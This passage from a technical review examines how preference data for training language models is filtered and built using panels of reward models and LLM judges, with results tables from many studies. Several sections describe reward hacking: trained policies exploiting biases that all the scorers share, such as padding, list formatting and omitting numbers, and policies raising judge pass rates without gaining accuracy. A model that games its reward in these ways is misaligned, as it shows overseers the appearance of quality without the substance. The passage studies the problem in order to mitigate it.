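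Two further experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that correct labels aren't enough to ensure that training improves a model. In one, they always used the clean original as the chosen version. These labels were about as accurate as labels can be, but the model collapsed because it learned to suppress everything except the original. In the other, they trained each model on unanimous pairs made from another model's output. This generally helped less than training on pairs from its own output, and in one case it lowered the overall DNSMOS score below that of the untuned model. The source of the responses can therefore matter as much as how carefully the panel filters them, which is another reason to be cautious about DMAPO's lead over its rivals.

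### Translation and the problem of related metrics

Machine translation has the best evidence on what happens when the filter and the evaluation use similar scorers. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 example translations out of a pool of 10 million. One version used random examples, and three others used the examples that a particular metric scored highest. These are the results for English to Chinese:

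| Examples chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 26.16 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 24.16 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 23.07 |

Filtering beat random selection of the same amount of data, even when measured by BLEU, which just counts words and phrases shared with a human translation. But each of the three filtering metrics gave the highest score to the model trained on the data it selected. Evaluating with XCOMET alone would therefore make XCOMET look like the best filter, and likewise for MetricX. Comparing chat filters with only one reward model has the same problem.

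Scoring with a different but related metric doesn't remove the inflation. Pombal and colleagues also used a metric to pick the best of 20 candidate translations, which distorts scores more than filtering does. With COMET as the metric, translations gained almost two COMET points even when their letter overlap with the reference had not changed. Normally, people prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time when the gap is that large. Picking with BLEURT, a metric that correlates with COMET at 0.75, also inflated COMET scores, but by less. Comparisons between COMET and human scores showed the same kind of inflation.

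*Mitigating metric bias in minimum bayes risk decoding* (Kovacs, 2024) also found larger gains on the metric used to pick translations and on similar metrics. Human raters preferred translations picked by several metrics together to those picked by one. This is direct evidence that a panel can beat a single scorer, but the panel chose finished translations, not training data.

### What a fair test needs

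A test of whether agreement improves training needs four things.

- **Equal data size.** Otherwise a shorter training run could explain the result. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) does this properly for filters based on margins: every method keeps 40% of the pairs, and the baseline is a random 40%.
- **A single-scorer control.** The panel's best member should filter the same pool down to the same size, with the same balance of good and bad examples.
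- **Evaluators unrelated to the panel.** A reward model that wasn't on the panel doesn't qualify if it has the same base model or training data.
- **Human raters.** They should compare the panel's model with the single scorer's model, since a comparison with the untrained model says nothing about agreement.

| Study | Equal size | Single scorer | Unrelated evaluators | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
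| Yeh and Li | No | GPT-4o, but no committee member | GPT-4o only | Only to check GPT-4o |
| Yeh and colleagues | No | Yes | GPT-4o only | No |
| Yao and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but without bad examples | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unclear for one model | Yes | No | Only against untuned models |

No study in the table meets all four conditions. Skywork's human check compared one reward model with two, but people judged the labels rather than the answers of a model trained on them. Two of the chat studies included a single scorer from the panel. In HH-Clean, the single-scorer version came within 0.1 of the committee, and in DMAPO, it had no bad examples to learn from.

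The test would also need repeated training runs and far more prompts than the 100 to 200 used in the chat studies. The difference between a panel and its best member could well be as small as a 55–45 preference, and telling that from an even split takes about 780 comparisons, not counting ties.

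## What an agreement filter discards

If a filter required all eight of the reward models that Yeh and colleagues used to agree with a label, it would discard 63% of HH-RLHF. Yet only 26% of the labels had the support of fewer than half the models, so many of the discarded labels are probably not mistakes. Disputed pairs fall into four groups:

| Reason for the dispute | Example | What dropping the pair loses |
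|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The annotator preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of study tips | Nothing |
| Near tie | Two very similar questions about what kind of running the user has in mind | Little |
| Too hard for some scorers | A maths solution that only one scorer can follow | A good label on a hard problem |
| Taste or values | Whether to describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | The view of people the scorers do not side with |

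Only the wrong labels are plainly noise.

An agreement filter can easily discard hard pairs by accident. Suppose one of three scorers can evaluate maths solutions and labels 95% of pairs correctly, while the other two choose at random. All three agree on a quarter of the pairs, and 95% of those labels are right, but the competent scorer alone would have labelled every pair with the same accuracy. DMAPO's drop in maths performance may be a related case, if its conciseness prompt led to long derivations being rejected.

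### Ten reward models and one dataset

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to sort a whole dataset in this way in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For every pair, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins, and they treated the mean as the strength of the preference. The mean was −5.86 for the study-tips pair, 0.0027 for the running pair, and 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other supplied one.

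The mean was below zero for about 25% of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. This is close to the 26% of labels that most of the eight public models later did not support. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 relabel held-out pairs. Its labels matched the originals for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4% of pairs with means near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest means.

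The standard deviation was a poor measure of doubt. It was largest at both ends of the scale, where the models agreed on which response was better but not on how much better. It was 0.99 for the address pair and only 0.22 for the running pair.

Wang and colleagues then split the training data into tenths by mean margin and trained a new reward model on each:

- The weakest 20% of pairs produced models that did worse than guessing on held-out pairs.
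- The next 20% produced models that did about as well as guessing.
- The rest produced much better models, but the strongest 10% did not produce the best one.

Flipping the labels in the weakest 20% turned them into useful training data, but this doesn't prove that all of the original labels were wrong. Sorting by margin groups together labels that run against the general pattern of the data, and a model trained only on those will learn the opposite pattern. This would happen whether the annotators were careless or were careful but had different taste from the majority.

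On the strongest pairs, the training loss soon fell almost to zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned surface patterns, although they do not identify any. The explanation is plausible, because the correction from each pair fades as its margin grows. Once a crude cue separates the responses, the model has little reason to learn anything subtler. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, helped considerably. With α as the assumed chance of a wrong label, the loss becomes

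−(1 − α) log σ(margin) − α log σ(−margin)

With α = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, so the model gains nothing by pushing the scores further apart.

Yeh and colleagues also found real mistakes among the labels that reward models reject, but later results weaken the case for flipping them. Yeh and Li usually got better results by removing suspect pairs than by flipping them, and many of the flips that Skywork's older reward models proposed were wrong.

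### Large margins or small ones

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for keeping the pairs with large margins. Their starting point is that a dataset usually records one vote per pair, although people might split. Let p be the probability that an annotator would pick the chosen response, and m the reward model's margin. The loss on the recorded vote is −log σ(m). Averaged over many annotators, it would be −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m). The two differ by (1 − p)m, and Lin and colleagues write the average squared difference over the dataset as

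error = [Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²] × E(m²)

where E is the average over pairs and Var the variance. The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, hence "high and consistent".

This argument splits the error into two factors, which assumes that p and m vary independently, but Lin and colleagues estimate p from m, as σ(m). With that substitution, the difference for a single pair is zero at a tie, peaks at a margin of about 1.3 and then shrinks, which would make near ties some of the safest pairs. Their conclusion is easier to defend using the variance of the correction that each vote makes to the margin. That variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.05 when 95% of people agree, so a vote on a near tie mostly adds noise.

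Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the size of their margins and kept subsets ranging from the top 40% to all of them. They trained new reward models on these subsets and used those models to train language models with reinforcement learning. They then used GPT-4 to compare the language models' responses with the chosen responses in the test set.

| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset | Share kept in that subset |
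|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Picking the best subset after seeing the results makes both subset columns look better than they should, but the large-margin subsets still clearly outperform the random ones. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping 50–60% of the pairs. They attribute the decline below that range to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference, and Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for their strongest tenth. Because the filter uses the absolute size of the margin, it can also keep a pair that the first reward model scores strongly against the label, and it would probably keep the study-tips pair.

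Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, built new pairs instead of filtering old ones. For each prompt, a model wrote 200 responses and a reward model scored them. The researchers picked out the best response, the worst, and those closest to five points on the scale: the mean μ, and one and two standard deviations σ above and below it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models with DPO. These are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

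| Rejected response | Chosen: μ + 2σ | Chosen: best of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| μ − 2σ | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| μ − σ | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| μ | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| μ + σ | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| μ + 2σ | – | 25.9% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend using a rejected response with a reward of μ − 2σ. For this model, anything from μ − 2σ to μ works equally well, while the very worst response and one almost as good as the chosen response work less well. The advantage of μ − 2σ is clearer in the two Mistral models. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which suggests overfitting.

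These results hardly conflict with those of Lin and colleagues. In both studies, training on pairs with small margins works badly, training on pairs with large margins works well, and selecting only the most extreme pairs does some harm. A filter that requires agreement and then keeps the largest margins could easily select pairs that are too extreme.

The main case against agreement filtering comes from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025). Its method keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, as measured by the probabilities of a model already trained with DPO. Negative margins count as smallest, so the method favours the pairs that an agreement filter would drop. On four datasets, reward models trained on this tenth were 1.3 to 4.0 percentage points more accurate than those trained on a random tenth, and came within 2.3 points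 of those trained on all the data. Qi and colleagues argue that training makes larger corrections on such pairs. That is true, but a wrong label also causes a large correction, so large corrections alone can't show that the pairs are good.

Label quality may explain the dispute. Three of Qi and colleagues' four datasets have machine-made labels, where a small margin may reflect a subtle but real difference. In HH-RLHF, a small margin often reflects a bad label, and when Lin and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest margins first, their reward models fell below 50% accuracy. But the fourth dataset, SHP, has human labels, and small-margin pairs beat random ones there too. Qi and colleagues did not test HH-RLHF, so the dispute remains open.

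### When both responses are good

Reward models disagree much more when neither response is clearly worse. Yin and Shi (2026), in *From Individual to Common*, report that reward models agree on about 80–90% of pairs in common datasets with clear quality gaps. For their own dataset, Donkey, GPT-4o answered each of 10,000 open-ended prompts twice. Skywork's reward model agreed with another reward model, ArmoRM, on 63% of these pairs and with two small LLM judges on 58% and 53%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

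Yin and Shi trained Gemma-2-2B on different versions of the data. They scored each resulting model by its average win rate on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with a Qwen model as judge.

| Training labels | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 0 | 42.6% |
| Random | 10,000 | 46.4% |
| Skywork | 10,000 | 56.4% |
| ArmoRM | 10,000 | 54.7% |
| Skywork, selected by its own ranking | about 6,000 | 52.1% |
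| ArmoRM, selected by its own ranking | about 6,000 | 52.0% |
| Pairs on which both agree | about 6,000 | 55.9% |
| Both agree, random labels on the rest | 10,000 | 54.6% |

This is better evidence for agreement than most chat studies offer, because the single-scorer versions filter the same pool down to about the same size. Agreement beat them by almost four points, but its lead over the better single scorer on each benchmark was only 2.4 points, and there were no human raters.

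Discarding the disputed pairs saved training time but did not improve the model. A model trained on all 10,000 pairs with Skywork's labels scored slightly higher than one trained on the agreed pairs alone. Part of the disputed data was useful, but only with Skywork's labels, which added 1.8 points. ArmoRM's labels on the same pairs performed about as well as random ones (54.7% against 54.6%).

Agreement with a leading reward model did not predict which labels would be most useful either. Labels from a small Gemma 3 judge, which agreed with Skywork only 53% of the time, produced the best AlpacaEval score of any single scorer. That score was 54.8%, compared with 48.2% for Skywork's labels and 52.2% for the agreed pairs. The trained model was also a Gemma, which may have helped.

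The AlpacaEval score fell as the filter became stricter. Requiring two scorers to agree left 6,300 pairs and gave a score of 52.2%, requiring three left 4,000 pairs and gave 50.8%, and requiring four left 3,000 pairs and gave 46.7%. Yin and Shi attribute the drop to the shortage of data, which is likely but untested, since they did not hold the dataset size constant.

Small quality gaps between paired answers also seem to preserve other skills. When Yin and Shi widened the gap by replacing one of GPT-4o's two answers with one from a 1-billion-parameter model, the AlpacaEval score barely changed, but accuracy on a maths test fell from 21.4% to 16.8%.

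### When people disagree

Some pairs have no clear winner because people want different things. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human judgements on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Four of the six reward models tested had these correlations with the average human preference:

| Reward model | All pairs | 65% most similar in quality | 65% most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
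| INF-ORM 70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Part of the drop is statistical. When people are nearly evenly split on every pair, their preferences vary less, so the correlation falls even for a scorer that is as good as before. The low correlations for all pairs are more worrying. *Artificial Hivemind* also measured how predictable each response was to 56 ordinary language models. For every one of these models, predictability correlated better with human preferences than the scores of five of the six reward models did. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the paper's better-known claim that different models write much the same answers, but their criticism does not cover these tests of scorers.

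A margin threshold would not remove such pairs, according to a study by Zhang and colleagues of why annotators disagree. On one dataset, an LLM judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people held opposing preferences and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. Reward models' margins distinguished the two groups no better than guessing. The researchers' own reward models, which predict a spread of opinion instead of a single score, did somewhat better. Disagreement across a panel might also help, but the study did not test this.

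On these pairs, when people were divided over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. For ambiguous requests, it scored answers covering several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and clarifying questions 6.9. Filtering by agreement among similar judges would tend to discard the labels of annotators who favour refusals or clarifying questions.

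### How minority preferences disappear

A filter can remove a minority's preferences even if every annotator reports their view accurately. Suppose 70% of people prefer one style of answer and 30% another, and a dataset has 1,000 pairs with one answer in each style, each pair labelled by one person. About 700 labels favour the majority's style and 300 the minority's. Three independent scorers each favour the majority's style 70% of the time, as the population does, and the filter keeps a label only if all three agree with it.

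The filter keeps about 240 of the majority's labels (700 × 0.7³) and 8 of the minority's (300 × 0.3³), so the minority's share falls from 30% to 3%. If each scorer favoured the majority's style 90% of the time, about 510 majority labels would survive and probably none of the minority's. Either result would look like a success if the labels were checked against the majority view of new annotators, because the share counted as correct would rise from 70% to 97% or more.

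The filter can also discard more labels from some groups of people than from others. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judgements of what is offensive or socially acceptable vary with background and identity. If a group's members tend to share a view that the scorers reject, the filter will disproportionately remove their labels.

The usual reply is that a single model has to give some answer. A chatbot can't both comply with a request and refuse it, and inconsistent behaviour may be worse than either policy. Training on the unfiltered labels would favour the majority's style anyway, though less strongly. In the example, a reward model that fitted the original labels would give that style a 70% chance of winning, while one that fitted the filtered labels would give it 97%.

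That is a good reason to settle on a policy, but not to base it on the scorers' preferences. Those preferences can match a minority of people's, as the reward models' preference for vague answers did, and the filter then removes the majority's labels. The policy also doesn't have to be the one that either side prefers. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who have a model refuse if any user thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. For matters of taste, a model can also follow what each user asks for, though it is less likely to learn this from data in which one style always wins. To make these choices deliberately, developers need to know where people disagree. They can find out, for instance, by sending disputed pairs to several human annotators and keeping all their votes.

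## Choosing responses by search against a panel

Developers who use a panel to build new preference pairs, instead of filtering existing ones, usually take the highest-scoring of N responses to a prompt as the chosen response (best-of-N selection). The rejected response is either the lowest-scoring one or a random pick from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) calls these versions Best-vs-Worst and Best-vs-Random.

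Building pairs this way is a search, and a search favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, and a scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A response picked in advance has an average error of zero, while the highest-scoring response of four has an average error of +1.03, and the highest-scoring of 32 has one of +2.07. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, then on average half of the highest-scoring response's lead comes from better quality and half from error. Both halves grow as the search covers more responses.

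Searching through more responses doesn't always produce better training data. Xiao and colleagues raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, each time pairing the highest scorer with the lowest. The trained models didn't improve steadily, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. When they instead took the best of all the responses as chosen and the worst of only five as rejected, results improved with more responses, up to a point. Overrated top responses were therefore probably not the main problem in that experiment, which used a single reward model rather than a panel.

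### A trick that fools one scorer and a trick that fools all of them

Suppose a model writes four answers to one prompt, and three scorers rate each answer. Scorer A overrates answers full of citations, and all three overrate padding. The last column shows the mean of the three scores minus half their variance.

| Answer | True quality | A | B | C | Mean | Lowest | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
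| Accurate | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Thin | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Full of citations | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

Scorer A alone would pick the answer full of citations. Without the padded answer, the mean would pick it too, because A's error outweighs the other two scores, while the lowest score and the variance penalty would pick the accurate answer. With the padded answer included, all three panel rules pick the padded answer.

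An agreement filter would not catch the mistake afterwards. If the developer pairs the padded answer with the thin one, all three scorers agree with the wrong label.

The search also makes such answers more common in the data. If the model pads 5% of its responses, about 10% of randomly drawn pairs contain a padded one, but a set of 32 responses to one prompt has an 81% chance of containing at least one. If the panel reliably prefers padded responses, most of the chosen responses will be padded.

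### Five reward models that differ only by seed

The early evidence on panels under search comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which studied the point past which the scorer's rating keeps rising while true quality falls. To avoid the cost of human judgments, the researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They had it label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

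Each panel had five reward models with identical training data and settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the scores R₁ to R₅ in three ways:

- the mean
- the worst case, min Rᵢ
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance

The search then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules ended about 30% above the average single reward model, and none led to a fall in true quality. With 25% label noise, the gain reached about 75%. Quality eventually fell under the mean but not under the two cautious rules.

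With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but did not remove it. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model (a weight of 0.01) prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance. With noisy labels, training on the mean moved the policy towards responses that some of the five models overrated. The variance among the models grew about 2.5-fold, compared with about 20% when the policy trained with the variance penalty.

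These results are encouraging, but the experiment left out an important source of shared error, which is systematic bias in the labels. The large reward model both defined true quality and supplied the labels, and the flipped labels were wrong at random, so the small models had no systematic bias to learn. If the labels had come from human annotators who like padding, all five models would have learned to score padding higher.

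### Separate pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less reassuring results. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common collection. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A panel could consist of five models from different pretraining runs or five fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model.

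The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged when one of them had chosen the responses. The table shows the average scores that the largest reward models (3 billion parameters) gave to summaries of Reddit posts.

| Responses per prompt | Scored by the model that chose | By models from the same pretraining run | By models from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
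| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The overstatement, which is the gap between the first and last columns, grows from 0.27 at four responses to 0.53 at 64. Models from the same pretraining run miss about half of it. Models from other runs catch more, but their scores could also be too high, since all the models learned from the same human labels.

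A panel with separate pretraining runs gave the best results. These are the shares of prompts on which the selected response beat one from the unaided model, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning runs | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger model had been trained on the same preference data, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. Both kinds of panel again beat single models. The advantage of separate pretraining was significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

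The differences were larger with reinforcement learning. On dialogue, with the smallest reward models and a weak drift penalty, the trained policy's average score from the larger model was −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with the mean of five models from separate fine-tuning runs, and 1.22 with the mean of five from separate pretraining runs. With a penalty four times as strong, all three scores were between 1.43 and 1.51, so a more varied panel mattered most when the weak penalty left the policy freer to exploit the reward.

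Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that even the best panels had failed to prevent. They found five:

- Dialogue answers turned into lists. About half of the answers had this format after training, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied much longer stretches of the original post.
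- News summaries became shorter when the reward was for factual accuracy.
- They left out numbers, which removes one way of being wrong.

This probably happens because the policy moves far from the reward models' training data, into a region where they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Because the models agree there, a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

Much of the later work has tried to reduce the compute that panels need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several designs, including one base model with several scoring layers, sets of small add-on weights, and a single model made by averaging the weights of several. Many of these designs give up the separate pretraining that helped most. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) drops the panel and uses a single reward model to make best-of-N selection more pessimistic, on the grounds that running several models takes too much compute.

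### What a very large panel converges to

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) has since confirmed the pattern in theory. It studies a policy trained on the average score of n reward models drawn from the same source, such as repeated training runs. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy trained on the source's average reward model, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. If the average model is unbiased, the policy trained on it is the best achievable for that penalty. If the average model is biased, the n-model policy converges to one that exploits the bias. The paper proves this for policies that solve the training problem exactly, and doesn't test panels experimentally.

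By the same mathematics, the effect of a shared bias grows rapidly as the drift penalty weakens. With a penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. An undeserved bonus of 1.2 for padding multiplies the odds of a padded answer against an equally good plain one by e^(1.2/β), which is 3.3 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.3. Averaging over more scorers doesn't change this factor if they all give the same bonus.

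### A limit on how far search can overstate quality

Afrin and Shihab give an upper bound for the best-of-K case, where K is the number of responses. Let R be the panel's average score for the response it selects and q that response's true quality. The overstatement is R − q, and on average

E[R − q] ≤ b̄ + √(2v ln K)

Here b̄ is the average of the constants that the scorers add for each prompt. These constants don't affect which response wins. The spread of the panel's average error after subtracting b̄ is measured by v, and ln is the natural logarithm. If this remaining error follows a normal distribution, v is its variance. Otherwise, v must be large enough that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v.

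The proof is short. Let z be the panel's average error on one response, without the constant:

1. The condition on v means that the expected value of e^(tz) is at most e^(t²v/2) for any t.
2. For positive t, e raised to t times the largest of K errors can't exceed the sum of the K separate terms. Its expected value is therefore at most K·e^(t²v/2).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln K)/t + tv/2.
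4. Choosing t = √(2 ln K / v) makes this as small as possible, which gives √(2v ln K). The selected response's error can't be larger than the largest error, so the bound covers it too.

The similar and varied panels of three scorers from the earlier discussion of shared and individual error had average-error variances of 0.93 and 0.40. Leaving out b̄, the bounds are:

| Panel | K = 4 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
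| Any panel | 1.67√v | 2.63√v |
| Similar scorers (v = 0.93) | 1.61 | 2.54 |
| Varied scorers (v = 0.40) | 1.05 | 1.67 |

Searching 32 responses instead of four raises the bound by 58%. The varied panel has nearly the same bound with 32 responses as the similar panel has with four. Adding scorers to the similar panel would hardly lower its bound, because v can't fall below its shared part, which is 0.9.

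The bound is fairly loose. With normal errors and equally good responses, the average overstatement is 1.03√v for four responses and 2.07√v for 32. Afrin and Shihab also bound the loss of true quality, relative to the best available response, at 2√(2v ln K). In their simulations, the actual loss never exceeded 12% of that limit.

Finding v is a more serious difficulty. Suppose the only error is the 1.2 bonus on 5% of responses. Its variance is 0.068, and using that as v with K = 32 gives a limit of 0.69. But if the responses are equally good, the top scorer's overstatement averages 0.91 after subtracting the average bonus. The variance understates the risk from a shared error that is rare but large. Afrin and Shihab propose a version that avoids this problem by assuming a known maximum error, but it gave no useful limit with 80 prompts, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs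 of responses. Neither version covers a policy that keeps learning from the panel unless the errors stay within the same limits throughout.

### Five reward models on school maths problems

Afrin and Shihab also ran an experiment with real reward models. They used SmolLM2, a very small language model with 360 million parameters, to write 32 answers to each of 320 maths problems, and measured true quality with an exact check of the final answer. They scored the answers with all 31 possible panels of five reward models and kept 120 problems for the final test.

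Using all five models together raised the share of correct selections only slightly, by 0.028 over the average single model (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). It clearly reduced overstatement, by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139).

No way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain mean. At least one correct answer existed for 44 of the 120 test problems, and the published averages convert to these counts:

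| Rule | Problems with a correct selection |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE (tries to remove shared distortions) | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Lowest score | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on error correlations | 13 |

The last three rules beat the mean by one problem. The generator solved only 3% of items, so with few correct answers to find, the test could easily have missed a real difference between the rules. A stronger generator would make a better test. Still, the panel failed to choose the correct answer in 32 of the 44 cases where one was available.

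### Why a good overall correlation can mislead

A scorer can match reference scores well across a dataset and still choose poorly among responses to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 rated four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the ratings with existing reference scores.

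The overall correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores lowered it to 0.27. Some prompts get better responses than others from every model, and both sets of scores reflect this. These differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. They raise the overall correlation but can't help pick a winner, because every candidate answers the same prompt.

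Landesberg measures the usefulness of a judge by its recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random pick)

GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for guessing, partly because it used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. In Landesberg's example, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that gives them all the same score picks at random and gets 0.74 on average, so its recovery is zero.

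Landesberg tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The problem is therefore much smaller for a strong judge, and newer judges may do better still. But the reference scores only approximate true quality. An easy test can also hide the weakness. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, but the model was no better at telling the similar responses apart.

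Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this. A rescaling that preserves their order raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. Asking GPT-5 to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Under a fixed budget, though, Landesberg found that comparing all four candidates in pairs did worse than scoring each one separately.

The test closest to building preference pairs used several responses from the same model. Overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2%. The test had only 24 prompts, so the result is only a warning. Landesberg didn't test panels, but the same problem applies to them. Two scorers can look highly correlated because both give higher scores to answers on the same prompts, so a developer who wants to know how they behave in a search has to compare their scores for different responses to the same prompt.

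### Dropping disputed responses during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy itself searches, and its responses change as it learns what the scorer rewards. LLM judges are also vulnerable to this search. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports policies that raise their judge's pass rate while their accuracy stays flat, making errors that judges from other families also miss. A panel of judges from different families may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

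Better judges may help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy eventually earned almost the maximum reward from the judge that trained it. Based on a stronger judge's scores, only the policies trained with judges that reason before scoring had actually improved. But the stronger judge is also a language model, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* cites work in which policies trained with reasoning judges did well partly by producing adversarial outputs.

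Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, apply an agreement rule inside the training loop. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes eight responses (rollouts) to each medical or scientific prompt. Two LLM judges rate every response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The method adds two steps:

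1. It divides the gap between the two ratings by the length of the scale. If the result exceeds a threshold τ, it replaces the response's reward with the average of the undisputed ones. The response is then neither above nor below average, so the policy learns nothing from it.
2. It reads the probability that each judge assigns to every rating from 1 to 5, instead of just the final rating. A judge whose probabilities are spread out gets less weight.

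With τ = 0.30 on a five-point scale, the rule drops a response if the ratings differ by more than 1.2 points. These are the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed responses dropped | 0.347 |
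| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed responses dropped | 0.364 |

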